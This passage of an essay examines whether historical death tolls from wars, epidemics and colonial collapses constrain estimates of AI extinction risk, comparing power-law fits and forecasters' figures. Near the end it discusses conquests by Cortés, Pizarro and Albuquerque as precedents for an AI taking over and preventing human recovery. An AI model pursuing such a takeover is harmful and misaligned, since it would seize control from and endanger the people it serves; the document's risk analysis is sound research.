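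The earthquake, whose tsunami killed more than 15,000 people, was also larger than expected. An official map from 2005 put the maximum magnitude off that coast at 7.7 to 8.0, but the 2011 earthquake measured 9.0. Part of the gap came from older magnitude scales, which level off at around 8. On one of them, the 2011 earthquake measures only 8.2, so past earthquakes may have looked smaller than they were. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that planners had "grossly underestimated" the earthquake they should design for.

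In 2008, TEPCO's own trial calculations, based partly on a tsunami in the year 869, gave waves of up to 10.2 metres and water reaching 15.7 metres on the site. The company asked for more studies. Its staff later told the National Research Council that one reason was the lack of any record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. But four earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more had struck similar faults elsewhere in the world within the past century, so a wider reference class would have included the kind of earthquake missing from the local record.

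These cases are a biased sample, because a ceiling that holds doesn't make the news, so we can't use them to estimate how often planners get it wrong. Both surprises also had precedents in older evidence, in 1804 and in 869. For extinction, by contrast, historians and geneticists have looked much further back than the written record and found no confirmed catastrophe that came close to killing everyone.

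### When the process changes

The 1/(n + 1) rule fails if later events come from a different distribution than earlier ones. Heat records are the best-studied example. Fischer and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2024, all-time records for daily heat on land were broken more than four times as often as they would have been in a stable climate, while cold records were broken about half as often. They also describe a wager from 1990 on whether one of the next three years would be the hottest in a century. The chance was around 5% assuming a stable climate and as high as 75% allowing for global warming, and the record was broken that same year.

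People who expect AI to be far more dangerous than earlier technologies are like those who bet that the climate would warm. They could be right even though the record of past catastrophes gives them little support, but they need evidence about how AI would cause a catastrophe, just as climatologists had evidence about what causes warming.

A gradual increase in the size of catastrophes would probably not make new records much more common. In a power law, the largest events are so much larger than the typical ones that a steady upward drift matters less as the series gets longer, according to Wergen. The available data also show no clear drift. Steinhardt tested whether catastrophes were spread evenly over the decades from 1500 to 1900 and found no significant departure from that, but this test of their frequency gives little evidence about how deadly they were.

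The assumption that catastrophes are independent is doubtful too. Famine had weakened Europeans before the Black Death arrived, so one disaster made the next one worse. Such links make very large jumps more likely than the formula implies.

The most serious problem for a forecast about AI is a new kind of event. Fischer and colleagues discuss rainfall from two mechanisms, one with a heavier tail. In the long run, the heavier-tailed mechanism sets nearly all the records, and only its own past events count towards n. Something similar may be true of catastrophes. The two deadliest events on Steinhardt's list are epidemics, and the table labels only five events as epidemics (the summary counts four). If wars and famines can't set records, the next epidemic on this scale has a 1 in 6 chance of setting one.

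If AI catastrophes are counted as a separate class, n is 0, and the rule gives a probability of 1/(0 + 1), or 1, that the first will be the worst so far. This is true by definition and implies nothing about how many people would die. The 0.56% chance of a tenfold jump applies to AI only if AI disasters follow the same distribution as the plagues, wars and famines.

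## What probability of extinction do past death tolls imply?

Past death tolls imply a chance of extinction of about 2% per century on some fitted curves and effectively zero on others. The tolls don't show which curve is right, because those disasters killed a small share of humanity, and estimating the chance of extinction means extrapolating each curve far beyond the data.

### Extending Steinhardt's line

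*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* puts disasters that kill at least 1% of humanity at 0.02 per year, and finds that those ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent. If r is the share killed, the yearly number of disasters that kill at least r is

0.0002 / r

At r = 10%, the last value in the essay, this gives 0.002 per year. At r = 100%, it gives 0.0002 per year, which is one extinction every 5,000 years on average, or about 2% per century.

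An extinction rate of 0.0002 per year is consistent with about 5,000 years of written history, which humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving, but not with the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Over that longer period, the expected number of extinctions would be 60, and the chance of having none would be e^(−60), or about 1 in 10²⁶. So either the curve bends down before it reaches 100% of humanity killed, or the rate used to be much lower.

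The rate may well have been lower in prehistory, when people had no cities for a plague to spread through and no states that could fight a world war. If that fully explains the difference, 2% per century could still be right today.

If large disasters have always been as frequent as they are now, the curve must bend well below the straight line. Based on how long humans have survived, the usual estimates put the risk of natural extinction almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year, and likely below 1 in 87,000. To stay within these limits, at most 3.6% or 0.6%, respectively, of the disasters that kill a tenth of humanity could go on to kill everyone, compared with 10% on the straight line.

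The data hint at a bend in the line, but among the smaller disasters rather than near extinction. The line predicts 0.2 disasters per year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, and Steinhardt counts only 0.08. Historians may have missed some of the smaller ones, or the true curve may be log-normal, which steepens as the share killed rises. If it steepens steadily, with frequency falling 4-fold from 0.1% to 1%, 10-fold from 1% to 10%, and 25-fold from 10% to 100%, the extinction rate is 0.00008 per year, or 0.8% per century. The chance of surviving 300,000 years is then still only e^(−24).

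Even the figure for 10% is partly an extrapolation, because Steinhardt takes the rates from the period since 1500, and both disasters on the list that killed more than a tenth of humanity happened before then.

### Building in a maximum

A power law makes the step from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion as likely as the step from 800 million to 8 billion, although there are only about 8 billion people to kill. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb deal with this in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) by transforming the death tolls before they fit a curve. If y is the share of humanity killed, and the smallest war in the data is negligible, their transformation amounts to

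z = −ln(1 − y)

For small disasters, z is almost the same as y, but it goes to infinity as y approaches 100%. One can therefore fit an ordinary power law to z and convert the results back to y without predicting a toll larger than the world's population.

Each time a disaster halves the number of people alive, z rises by 0.69, whether the population falls from 8 billion to 4 billion or from 10,000 to 5,000.

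| Share killed | Survivors out of 8 billion | z |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 billion | 0.105 |
| 50% | 4 billion | 0.69 |
| 90% | 800 million | 2.3 |
| 99% | 80 million | 4.6 |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | 14.3 |

The last value of z is 136 times the first. If z follows a power law with a tail index of 1, then 1 in 136 of the disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would leave fewer than 5,000 people, compared with 1 in 10 on Steinhardt's line. The probability of such a disaster is then about 1 in 68,000 per year, or 0.15% per century, which lies between the two limits from human survival. Accounting for the maximum in this fairly natural way therefore removes most of the conflict with prehistory.

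Cirillo and Taleb had a different purpose, which was to estimate the average death toll of a war. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* argues that the average of the wars we have seen severely underestimates it, because the rare wars that would contribute most to the true average mostly haven't happened yet. The 0.15% figure depends on the assumption that killing half of the last 10,000 people is exactly as hard as killing half of everyone, and nothing in their data shows this.

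### The dispute over war

Researchers have studied the sizes of wars more closely than those of other disasters, and they disagree even more about the probability of extinction. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths since 1816. Under that power law, any new war has a 1 in 200 chance of causing at least twice as many battle deaths as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion.

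Stephen Clare, who has written a series on conflict between great powers, turned this into a forecast for the years 2023 to 2099. Clare doubled the 3 in 10,000, mainly because wars kill civilians too, and then averaged over two hypotheses:

- Wars are as frequent as ever, at one every two years. About 38 wars would break out, with a 2.3% chance that one of them kills everyone. Clare gave this hypothesis 35%.
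- The world has become more peaceful since 1945, so wars are 80% rarer and half as likely to escalate that far. The chance of extinction is then 0.23%. Clare gave this 65%.

The weighted average is 0.95%. Clare had doubts about this figure from the start, because Clare found it hard to see how the Second World War could have gone on to kill every farmer in Australia. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated the chance at 0.1%, for much the same reason.

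According to Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, computer scientist Aaron Clauset's model gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a 5% chance of one within 400 years and a 95% chance within 11,000. Clauset did not extend the model to extinction, but extending the same power law to 8 billion deaths gives about 1.7% per century. Steinhardt's extrapolation gives 2%, so extending an unmodified power law tends to give similar estimates, whichever disasters it is based on.

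Vasco Grilo thought that all such estimates were far too high, because the tails of real distributions usually start to fall faster at some point. When David Roodman replaced a power law with a more flexible curve, the estimated chance of a solar storm as strong as the worst on record fell about a hundredfold. Grilo took the share of humanity that died as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014, doubled it to include civilians, and kept the deadliest tenth of the years. He then used a program to fit 111 types of curve to these data. The median estimate from the hundred best fits was about a 6 in 100 trillion chance of extinction through war per year.

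Clauset, who read a draft, warned that the bend Grilo saw may be due to chance. There are so few very large wars that the end of a true power law often looks steeper than it is. Grilo accepted this, but replied that the curve has to bend somewhere, since deaths can't exceed the population.

The hundred curves fit the data almost equally well but give very different probabilities of extinction. Their median is 6 in 100 trillion per year, while their mean is 0.13% per year, which is twenty billion times as high and about ten times Clare's figure. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that Grilo should have used something close to the mean. If the curves are rival hypotheses and the data can't show which is right, the overall probability is the average of the curves' probabilities, weighted by how plausible each curve is. For example, a curve that has a 10% chance of being right and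 puts extinction at 1% per year adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall annual probability, however small the other curves' probabilities are.

Grilo agreed with this in theory but preferred the median in practice, because low estimates barely affect the mean. The mean of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down to 0.00001% is 1.6%, and it would hardly change if the four lowest numbers were zero. Grilo also noted that medians have been more accurate than means for combined forecasts on the website Metaculus.

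Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because combining the opinions of many forecasters is a different problem from averaging over curves of which at most one is right. But giving the curves equal weight is also hard to defend. The 111 curves are just the ones included in a software library, and some deserve very little weight. The highest estimate from any curve is a 2.95% probability of extinction per year, at which humanity would have had a 0.3% chance of surviving the 199 years of data.

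**Changing weapons.** Clare agreed that the original estimate was too high but thought Grilo's correction went too far. Clare objected, among other things, that wars don't all come from the same distribution. Machine guns, bombers and a connected world helped make the Second World War so large, and weapons have changed again since. Grilo answered that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over six centuries, and that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962.

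Clare also objected to treating each year, rather than each war, as a separate draw, because a year of war makes another one likely. Grilo had a good reply, which is that a plain power law fitted to the yearly data gives 0.0122% per year, almost the same as the 0.0124% implied by Clare's forecast. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from the type of curve.

Grilo's preferred figure amounts to one extinction in about 16 trillion years. Given the war in Ukraine, the tension over Taiwan and the existence of 12,000 nuclear warheads, Clare suspected that something was wrong with the estimate. Raising it to even 1 in 10,000 per year would take evidence about 1.6 billion times more probable if the danger is real than if it isn't. Grilo replied that people have no reliable intuition for such small numbers, and tend to guess between 1% and 99% for anything they don't understand. Grilo also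 called the figure a starting point that could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Clare's own estimate, Grilo pointed out, implies that about 15% of wars that kill a tenth of humanity in a year would kill everyone. Clare thought that was high, and conceded that the 0.95% might be ten times too large.

One reader suggested testing the method on asteroids. Hardly anyone has died from an asteroid in the past 200 years, so curves fitted to those deaths would imply that an impact killing a billion people is almost impossible, although geologists know that huge impacts happen. Grilo replied that deaths from asteroids are at least seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, while deaths in the worst year of war are only about two and a half short. The distinction is fair, but it implies that the method becomes less reliable the further it extrapolates beyond recorded deaths, and even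 for war it must extrapolate by a factor of 330.

Shalizi, a statistician who has worked with Clauset on the same problem, found that many supposed power laws fit the data only with a cut-off that makes the largest events much rarer. *Rah Power Laws* quotes Shalizi's remark that this cut-off is "precisely what squelches" the giant disasters, and treats this as good news. For wars, a power law and a log-normal curve fit about equally well. Clauset called Grilo's calculations fun but not science.

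### A longer record, and epidemics

Grilo's second study, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. The 111 curves were again useless as a group. Their median annual probability of extinction was zero, and the 95th percentile was 5%. At a 5% annual risk, humanity would have had a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving those six centuries.

The curve that statistical theory recommends for tails, the generalised Pareto, did no better. On the first set of data it put extinction at exactly zero, while the plain power law gave 0.0122% per year. On the second set it gave 0.035%, and the plain power law gave zero. (Grilo notes that it fitted the second set badly.)

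Grilo therefore put more trust in fitting power laws to ever smaller groups of the deadliest years. The chance of extinction is close to Clare's 0.012% per year when the fit uses about half of the years, but about 9 in a trillion when it uses only the 32 deadliest.

The 32 years are a weak basis for that number, because most of them probably come from one war. Grilo reports that the deadliest years fell in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. The war lasted from 1618 to 1648, and thirty of the 601 years have death fractions between 0.6% and 1%. The years of a single long war tend to resemble one another, so the 32 years are probably close to a single independent observation. A curve fitted to thirty similar numbers will drop steeply whatever the true tail looks like.

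The death tolls for those years are also doubtful. To correct for conflicts missing from the records, Grilo relied on Peter Brecke's figures. Brecke, who compiled the data, described them as little better than a wild guess. The correction multiplies recorded deaths around 1630 by about twelve, including those in well-documented European wars. Thirty years at 0.6% or more a year add up to at least 18% of humanity, which would make the period deadlier than the Black Death.

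Grilo got a much less extreme result for epidemics since 1500 with the same approach. As the sample shrinks, the estimated chance of extinction rises and falls between about 0.0001% and 0.08% per year. It becomes astronomically low only when two years are left, and Grilo dismissed that fit because the sample is far too small. The correction affects this result too. In the adjusted data, epidemics killed 10% of humanity in 1520, while the usual estimates for that year's epidemic in Mexico are below 2% of humanity.

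| Deaths | Curve | Extinction per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, famines and epidemics | Steinhardt's line | 0.02% | 2% |
| The same | Steinhardt's rates with Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| Wars | Clare's average of two power laws | 0.012% | 1.2% |
| Wars, 1816–2014 | Mean of Grilo's 100 best curves | 0.13% | 12% |
| The same | Median of the same curves | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
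| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Power law, deadliest half of years | about 0.012% | about 1.2% |
| The same | Power law, deadliest 32 years | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Epidemics, 1500–2023 | Power law, years above 0.2% | 0.02% | 2% |
| The same | Power law, years above 7.3% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

*The second row and most of the figures per century are calculations from the published rates.*

The amount of evidence needed to support a high estimate for AI depends on the choice of curve. Evan Hubinger puts the probability that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years at 10%. To reach that estimate from the 0.2% per decade that Steinhardt's line gives, someone would need evidence 55 times more probable if AI is going to kill everyone in that time than if it isn't. The factor is about 750 with Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, and about 170 billion with Grilo's median for wars. A sceptic who says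 that a high estimate needs extraordinary evidence because of past death tolls could mean any of these factors, and the data don't favour the largest.

### Does a high estimate for AI contradict itself?

Grilo has also used power laws to argue that high estimates of extinction risk are inconsistent. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, had given rough figures of 30% for extinction from AI and 20% for superintelligent AI arriving within ten years. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% chance of extinction in the next decade. Power laws fitted to battle deaths have an average exponent of 1.6, so Grilo reckons that a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity has a 10^(−1.6), or 2.5%, chance of killing ten times that share, which is everyone. For the 6% to be right, the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity would have to be 6% / 10^(−1.6), or 239%, which is impossible.

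The calculation wrongly uses 1.6 as the tail index. That exponent describes how common wars of *about* a given size are. The tail index, which covers all wars of *at least* that size, is smaller by one, because adding up everything beyond x under a curve proportional to x^(−1.6) gives something proportional to x^(−0.6). Braumoeller's figures confirm this, since the probability falls about 17-fold between 30 million battle deaths and 8 billion, and a tail index of 1.6 would make it fall more than 7,000-fold.

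| Tail index | Chance of losing a tenth of humanity, if extinction is 6% | If extinction is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (wars) | 24% | 40% |
| 1 (Steinhardt) | 60% | 100% |
| 1.6 (Grilo's calculation) | 239% | 398% |

With the right index, Dickens's 6% implies a 24% chance of losing a tenth of humanity within ten years, which is alarming but perfectly possible. Hubinger's 10% implies a 40% chance.

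A better version of the argument uses smaller disasters. If the power law's index is 0.6, a 6% chance of extinction per decade implies about six AI disasters per year that each kill at least 80,000 people. Nothing like that is happening, so Dickens can't hold both the 6% and the power law, unless the power law applies only once superintelligent AI exists.

Dickens abandoned the power law. He argued that power laws tend to describe mixtures of many different events, such as deaths from all causes combined, and he saw no reason why a single kind of event should follow one. He thought superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one, and he put the chance that an AI disaster kills about a tenth of humanity in the next ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000. Such a disaster might happen if a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons.

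This answer is consistent, because the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity can't be lower than the chance of extinction, and 6.1% meets that condition. But if AI will either kill everyone or cause no catastrophe, past death tolls don't support Dickens's 30% either, and that estimate has to rest entirely on arguments about what a superintelligent AI would do.

Grilo doesn't apply the tiny figures for war to AI. In the exchange with Clare, Grilo agreed that a yearly risk of 6 in 100 trillion would make no sense for AI, and suggested the extinctions of other species as a better comparison. Grilo puts the probability of extinction from any cause in the next ten years below one in a million. For extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100, Grilo got 0.004% by fitting a power law to Metaculus forecasts of smaller AI disasters.

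### The slope in the superforecasters' numbers

The superforecasters' median forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply a curve relating death toll to probability for each risk. In Hadshar's figures for 2100, a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is 6 times as likely as extinction for AI, 54 times as likely for nuclear war and 560 times as likely for natural pathogens. These ratios correspond to tail indices of 0.75, 1.7 and 2.7.

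The superforecasters therefore seem to have assumed that the curve for plagues and nuclear war drops steeply before extinction, while the curve for AI hardly bends. The index for AI is close to those of the unbent power laws for wars and for Steinhardt's catastrophes. Their estimate for extinction from AI is low, at 0.38%, mainly because they gave an AI disaster of any kind only a 2.13% chance.

The ratio for AI also changes with the date.

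| Disasters per extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 100 | 24 | 6 |
| AI experts | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 10 | 230 | 21 |

*Calculated from Hadshar's medians. The top fifth are the 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts.*

The two larger groups seem to expect that an AI disaster this decade would leave many survivors, but that a later one, caused by more capable systems, often would not. The figures in the last row fluctuate, presumably because they come from so few people.

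A ratio of medians is not strictly a conditional probability, and can be far from what any forecaster believes. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of a disaster at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the probability of extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 0.4%, respectively. The median is 2% for disaster and 0.4% for extinction, a ratio of 5, but the forecasters' own ratios are about 1, 200 and 25. This distortion probably can't explain a hundredfold gap between AI and natural plagues, but the difference between the superforecasters' 6 and Steinhardt's 10 could easily be noise.

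## Do near-total losses of regional populations undermine the argument?

Near-total losses of regional populations undermine part of the argument, because a disaster can kill nine-tenths of the people it reaches and still kill only a tenth of humanity, or far less. But they do much less to support a high estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. Most of the worst losses took decades and involved several separate disasters, and nearly every population left descendants.

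The death fraction of a disaster is the product of two numbers:

death fraction = share of humanity exposed × share of the exposed who die

About 11% of humanity lived in the Americas in 1492, and the population there fell by about 90% over the next century, a loss of roughly 10% of humanity. The Black Death also killed about 10% of humanity, but by Fabiano's figures it killed only a quarter of the people in the affected regions, which held 39% of the world's population. The global percentages don't show this difference in regional death rates. If a disaster caused by AI reached everyone, only the death rate among those reached would limit the toll.

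### The size of the losses

The table lists some of the worst collapses and two epidemics that killed a much smaller share of the population. The figures for the Americas and the Inca heartland come from *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019), those for central Mexico from *Columbus and COVID-19* (Lovell, 2020), and those for Iceland from *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003).

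| Population | Before | After | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 60.5 million (1492) | 6 million (1600) | 108 years | 90% |
| Central Mexico | 25.2 million (1518) | 1.1 million (1605) | 87 years | 96% |
| Inca heartland | 9 million (about 1530) | 670,000 (1620) | 90 years | 93% |
| Tasmania | 3,000–7,000 (1803) | about 50 (1847) | 44 years | 98–99% |
| Rapa Nui (Easter Island) | at least 3,000 (1862) | 110 (1877) | 15 years | at least 96% |
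| Mandan, upper Missouri | 1,600–2,000 (1837) | 125–150 (1838) | 1 year | 91–94% |
| Iceland, smallpox | 50,000 (1707) | 32,000 | 1 year | 36% |
| Fiji, measles | 150,000 (1875) | 110,000 | months | 27% |

*The figures for Tasmania, Rapa Nui, the Mandan and Fiji are commonly cited round estimates.*

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, added them up in every possible combination, and took the middle of the results. Half of the combinations fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million people. They did not judge which estimates were better, so this range measures how much scholars disagree. An error that many scholars share would not widen it.

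There is even less evidence for the population in 1600. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates of the population after the epidemics, and none for Amazonia, so they used the median of the published totals for both continents, which was 6 million.

The percentage lost depends heavily on the estimate of the starting population. If 6 million people were left in 1600, Alfred Kroeber's 1939 estimate implies a loss of 29%, and Henry Dobyns's much larger one implies 94%. Kroeber's estimate is probably far too low, because it relied on colonial counts made after many people had died. Jackson (2024) objects that the estimates behind the 90% figure have little concrete evidence to support them.

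For central Mexico, the Berkeley scholars Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated the population at seven dates, mostly from tribute and tax records.

| Year | Population | Fall since previous date | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1518 | 25.2 million | | |
| 1532 | 16.8 million | 33% | 2.9% |
| 1548 | 6.3 million | 63% | 5.9% |
| 1568 | 2.7 million | 57% | 4.1% |
| 1580 | 1.9 million | 30% | 2.9% |
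| 1595 | 1.4 million | 26% | 2.0% |
| 1605 | 1.1 million | 21% | 2.4% |

*Populations from Lovell; the falls are calculated from them.*

Critics think the first figure is much too high. Rudolph Zambardino put the population at contact at 5 to 10 million. But even his low estimate implies a loss of 78%, from 5 million to 1.1 million.

Jones points out that a decline of 2% to 3% a year, from a slight excess of deaths over births, could produce losses of 90% or more. A population that shrinks by 2% a year has 13% of its people left after a century, and one that shrinks by 3% has 5%. Other historians of Mexico think the population fell in a series of abrupt drops, but on either account no single event killed 90% of the people.

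### Hispaniola

Columbus's first colony was on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Modern estimates of the island's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million, although scholars work from essentially the same documents.

Ancient DNA supports the lower population estimates. Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues (2020), in *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, analysed the genomes of 174 people who lived in the region before or around the time of contact. In a small population, people from different places share more recent ancestors and therefore more long stretches of identical DNA. The team compared the X chromosomes of pairs of men and estimated an effective population of about 3,100 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico combined (95% confidence interval 1,530 to 8,150).

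The number of people alive is usually three to ten times the effective population. That gives about 9,000 to 31,000 people on the two islands, or 82,000 at most. Florida Museum's *Ancient DNA retells story of Caribbean's first people* puts the population of the whole Caribbean in the tens of thousands.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the first Spanish census, which counted 60,000 Indigenous people on Hispaniola alone in 1508. Either the census was too high, or the true population in 1492 was near or above the top of the genetic range. The genetic method averages over about twenty generations, so its estimate could be too low if the population grew rapidly shortly before Columbus arrived.

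If the two islands had 82,000 people in 1492, Hispaniola lost at most about a quarter of its people by 1508. If it had 4 million, as the friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported, it lost 98.5%. (Koch and colleagues give 85% for this case, which would fit a starting population of 400,000.) Hispaniola is therefore a poor example of a well-measured sudden collapse, though the eventual destruction of its people isn't in doubt. By 1570 only about 22,000 Indigenous people remained in the whole Caribbean.

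The ancestry of the Caribbean's Indigenous people survived. Fernandes and colleagues estimate that Cubans today have about 4% Indigenous ancestry on average, Dominicans 6% and Puerto Ricans 14%.

### Smaller peoples

Smallpox reached the Mandan in 1837 on the steamboat *St. Peter's*. The captain had ignored appeals to put a sick deckhand ashore, probably because he part-owned the company whose goods he was carrying, which faced fierce competition. The disease killed more than nine-tenths of the Mandan within about a year, without any conquest. These figures come from traders and visitors, who may have undercounted the survivors because some had moved in with neighbouring peoples.

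In Tasmania, violence and displacement played a much larger part. British settlers arrived in 1803, took the land and fought a war against its inhabitants. The colonial government then moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died of disease. Forty-seven people were left in 1847, but other Aboriginal Tasmanians lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait and have thousands of descendants today.

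On Rapa Nui, Peruvian slave raiders carried off perhaps 1,500 people in 1862 and 1863. The few who returned brought smallpox. Missionaries and planters later took other islanders to Tahiti and Mangareva, so the fall to 110 people overstates the share who died.

A new disease doesn't always come close to wiping out a population. In 1875, a British warship brought measles to Fiji, where almost nobody was immune. The epidemic killed about a quarter of the population, a far smaller share than the Mandan lost.

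### Why new diseases killed so many

In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby defined "virgin soil" epidemics as those that strike people who have had no previous contact with a disease and so are almost defenceless against it. Many later writers took this to mean that Native Americans had inherited weak immune systems. Jones, a historian and physician, argues that they misread Crosby, who played down genetic weakness and stressed malnutrition, the social chaos of colonisation and the lack of exposure in childhood.

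The genetic explanation has little direct support. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which left little time for Europeans to evolve resistance. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated peoples in the Amazon mounted normal immune responses to measles and to several vaccines. He suggested instead that the peoples of the Americas were so genetically similar that a virus adapted to one person would be unusually dangerous to the next. Jones calls this plausible but speculative.

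The lack of *acquired* immunity, which people get by surviving an infection, is better established. In European cities, smallpox and measles circulated constantly. Most people caught them as children, when the diseases tend to be milder, and survivors were protected as adults. Iceland had too few people to keep smallpox circulating. When the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed 36% of Icelanders in a single year according to Jones, though Koch and colleagues cite an estimate of 20% to 25%. Icelanders were Europeans, so inherited weakness can't explain their losses.

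When a whole village is vulnerable to a disease, most of its adults fall ill at once, and few people are left to nurse the sick, fetch water or harvest crops. An Aztec account of the smallpox epidemic in Tenochtitlán, which Lovell quotes, describes people starving in their beds because "everyone else was too sick to care for them". Some of the dead might have survived smallpox if someone had fed them.

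A series of epidemics could kill nearly everyone in a population even if each one left most people alive. Koch and colleagues name eight major diseases that struck the Americas and suppose that each killed 30% of the people still alive when it arrived. That would leave 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of the original population. The calculation assumes that every disease reached everyone and that births replaced none of the losses between epidemics.

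### Germs or conquest?

Koch and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to epidemics. Their critics think this understates the colonists' responsibility. *Beyond Germs* (2016), a volume on North America, argues that writers have exaggerated the impact of disease, and that war, enslavement and the seizure of land helped cause epidemics, made them deadlier and stopped populations from recovering. According to the BC Review's *Devastation beyond germs*, the book's central argument is that disease played a role but was not necessarily the dominant factor.

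The dispute affects what these cases imply about AI. If a new pathogen did nearly all the killing by itself, they mainly show how deadly an unfamiliar biological agent can be. If conquest did much of it, they more closely resemble the feared scenario in which a more capable AI takes what it wants and leaves people unable to recover.

*The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi-Bacci, 2006) compares peoples with different histories to argue that conquest, as well as disease, caused the population losses. The Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before the first smallpox epidemics struck the islands in 1518. In Peru, civil wars caused most of the decline during the first two decades of Spanish rule. The Guaraní of Paraguay, who should have collapsed too if disease alone determined the outcome, flourished despite repeated epidemics.

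The Taíno example is uncertain. Lovell cites a report by Columbus that two historians take as evidence of smallpox on Hispaniola in 1493, a quarter of a century before Livi-Bacci's date. If they are right, smallpox may have been killing the Taíno throughout their decline.

Historians also disagree about the first epidemic on the mainland. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) describes the historian Francis Brooks's claim that smallpox in Mexico in 1520 was a "mild attack" like those in Europe. Koch and colleagues instead use McCaa's estimate that the epidemic killed 30% to 50% of the population.

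War and hunger can make familiar diseases very deadly. Origins' *Early American Contagions* reports that in the American Civil War, smallpox killed 40% of the Union soldiers who caught it and measles killed 20%, although neither disease was new to the United States. High mortality in an Indigenous community therefore doesn't prove that its people were unusually vulnerable.

But disease sometimes emptied places before any colonists settled there. John Smith found the coast of New England well populated in 1614. Five years later, before the Pilgrims landed, another English captain found old settlements there empty. The Mandan hadn't lost a war either. Even Jones, whose work the critics build on, says infectious disease played a dominant role in the depopulation of the Americas as a whole.

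Most of the single epidemics that Koch and colleagues list killed between 20% and 60% of the affected population. The exceptions are an epidemic in Mexico in 1545–48, which killed an estimated 80%, and malaria in the north-western United States in the 1830s, which killed 87%. So a new disease could occasionally kill most of a population by itself, but losses above 90% usually required a series of epidemics. Conquest often made those epidemics worse and recovery harder.

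### Colonial contact as a precedent for AI

Some people who study AI risk use the conquests as a base rate. A superforecaster who commented on the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned forecasters found the history of colonialism and empire more persuasive than any long argument about AI. The commenter reasoned that a new class of agents more powerful than humans could become dominant, but thought the analogy quite weak because humans get to create these agents. AI developers have some influence over their systems' goals, whereas the Taíno had none over the Spaniards' goals, though how much influence developers have is one of the main things in dispute.

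A more detailed version of the argument uses Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean as precedents for a takeover. Each led a small expedition that seized control of a rich region within a few years, largely without support from home. Cortés landed with about one soldier for every thousand that Tenochtitlán had. On this account, the Europeans' weapons were better but not overwhelmingly so, and much of their success came from diplomacy and experience of earlier conquests. If so, an AI might not need overwhelmingly better technology to defeat a much larger opponent.

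Critics reply that Cortés owed much of his success to smallpox. Lovell, too, thinks Tenochtitlán fell mainly because of it. The Spaniards also had an army of Tlaxcalan allies, so counting only Cortés's own men exaggerates how lopsided the fight was. Defenders of the precedent answer that even a 90% loss of strength wouldn't cancel out a thousandfold advantage in numbers. This is weak, because a society that loses most of its people may also lose its commanders and its food supply, and with them most of its ability to fight. Their stronger answer is that disease gave Albuquerque no such help, but he mostly captured trading ports, which is much easier than conquering a civilisation.

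These conquests tell us more about takeover than about extinction. The Spaniards wanted living people to work for them and pay tribute. An AI that could run its own mines and factories would not have that reason to keep anyone alive.

The regional collapses still weaken the argument from death tolls in two ways. First, the victims had little warning from their own history. An Aztec who knew the toll of every famine and war in Mexico before 1518 would have had no good reason to expect the population to fall by 80% or more within a century. Anyone who assumed that no future toll could exceed the local record would have made the same mistake as the planners at Fukushima.

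Some local records are still useful. The Mandan had already lived through a smallpox epidemic in 1781, and Europeans in 1492 knew what plague could do. A wider reference class would have included useful precedents. But for a danger that threatens all of humanity, there is no other human society whose history we could consult.

The colonisation of the Americas also differed from plague in that the more capable party stayed. Survivors of the first wave of the Black Death in Europe inherited empty farms and could demand higher wages, whereas in much of the Americas colonists took the land and put the survivors to work. A hostile AI might likewise remain after the first disaster and prevent a recovery, so colonisation is a better comparison than plague for some scenarios.

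A population that has lost 90% of its people is still very far from extinction. We can measure how far by counting how many times each population halved.

| Loss | Number of halvings |
|---|---|
| The Americas, 1492–1600 | 3.3 |
| Central Mexico, 1518–1605 | 4.5 |
| Rapa Nui, 1862–77 | about 5 |
| Tasmania, 1803–47 | 6 to 7 |
| World population, from 8 billion to 5,000 | 20.6 |

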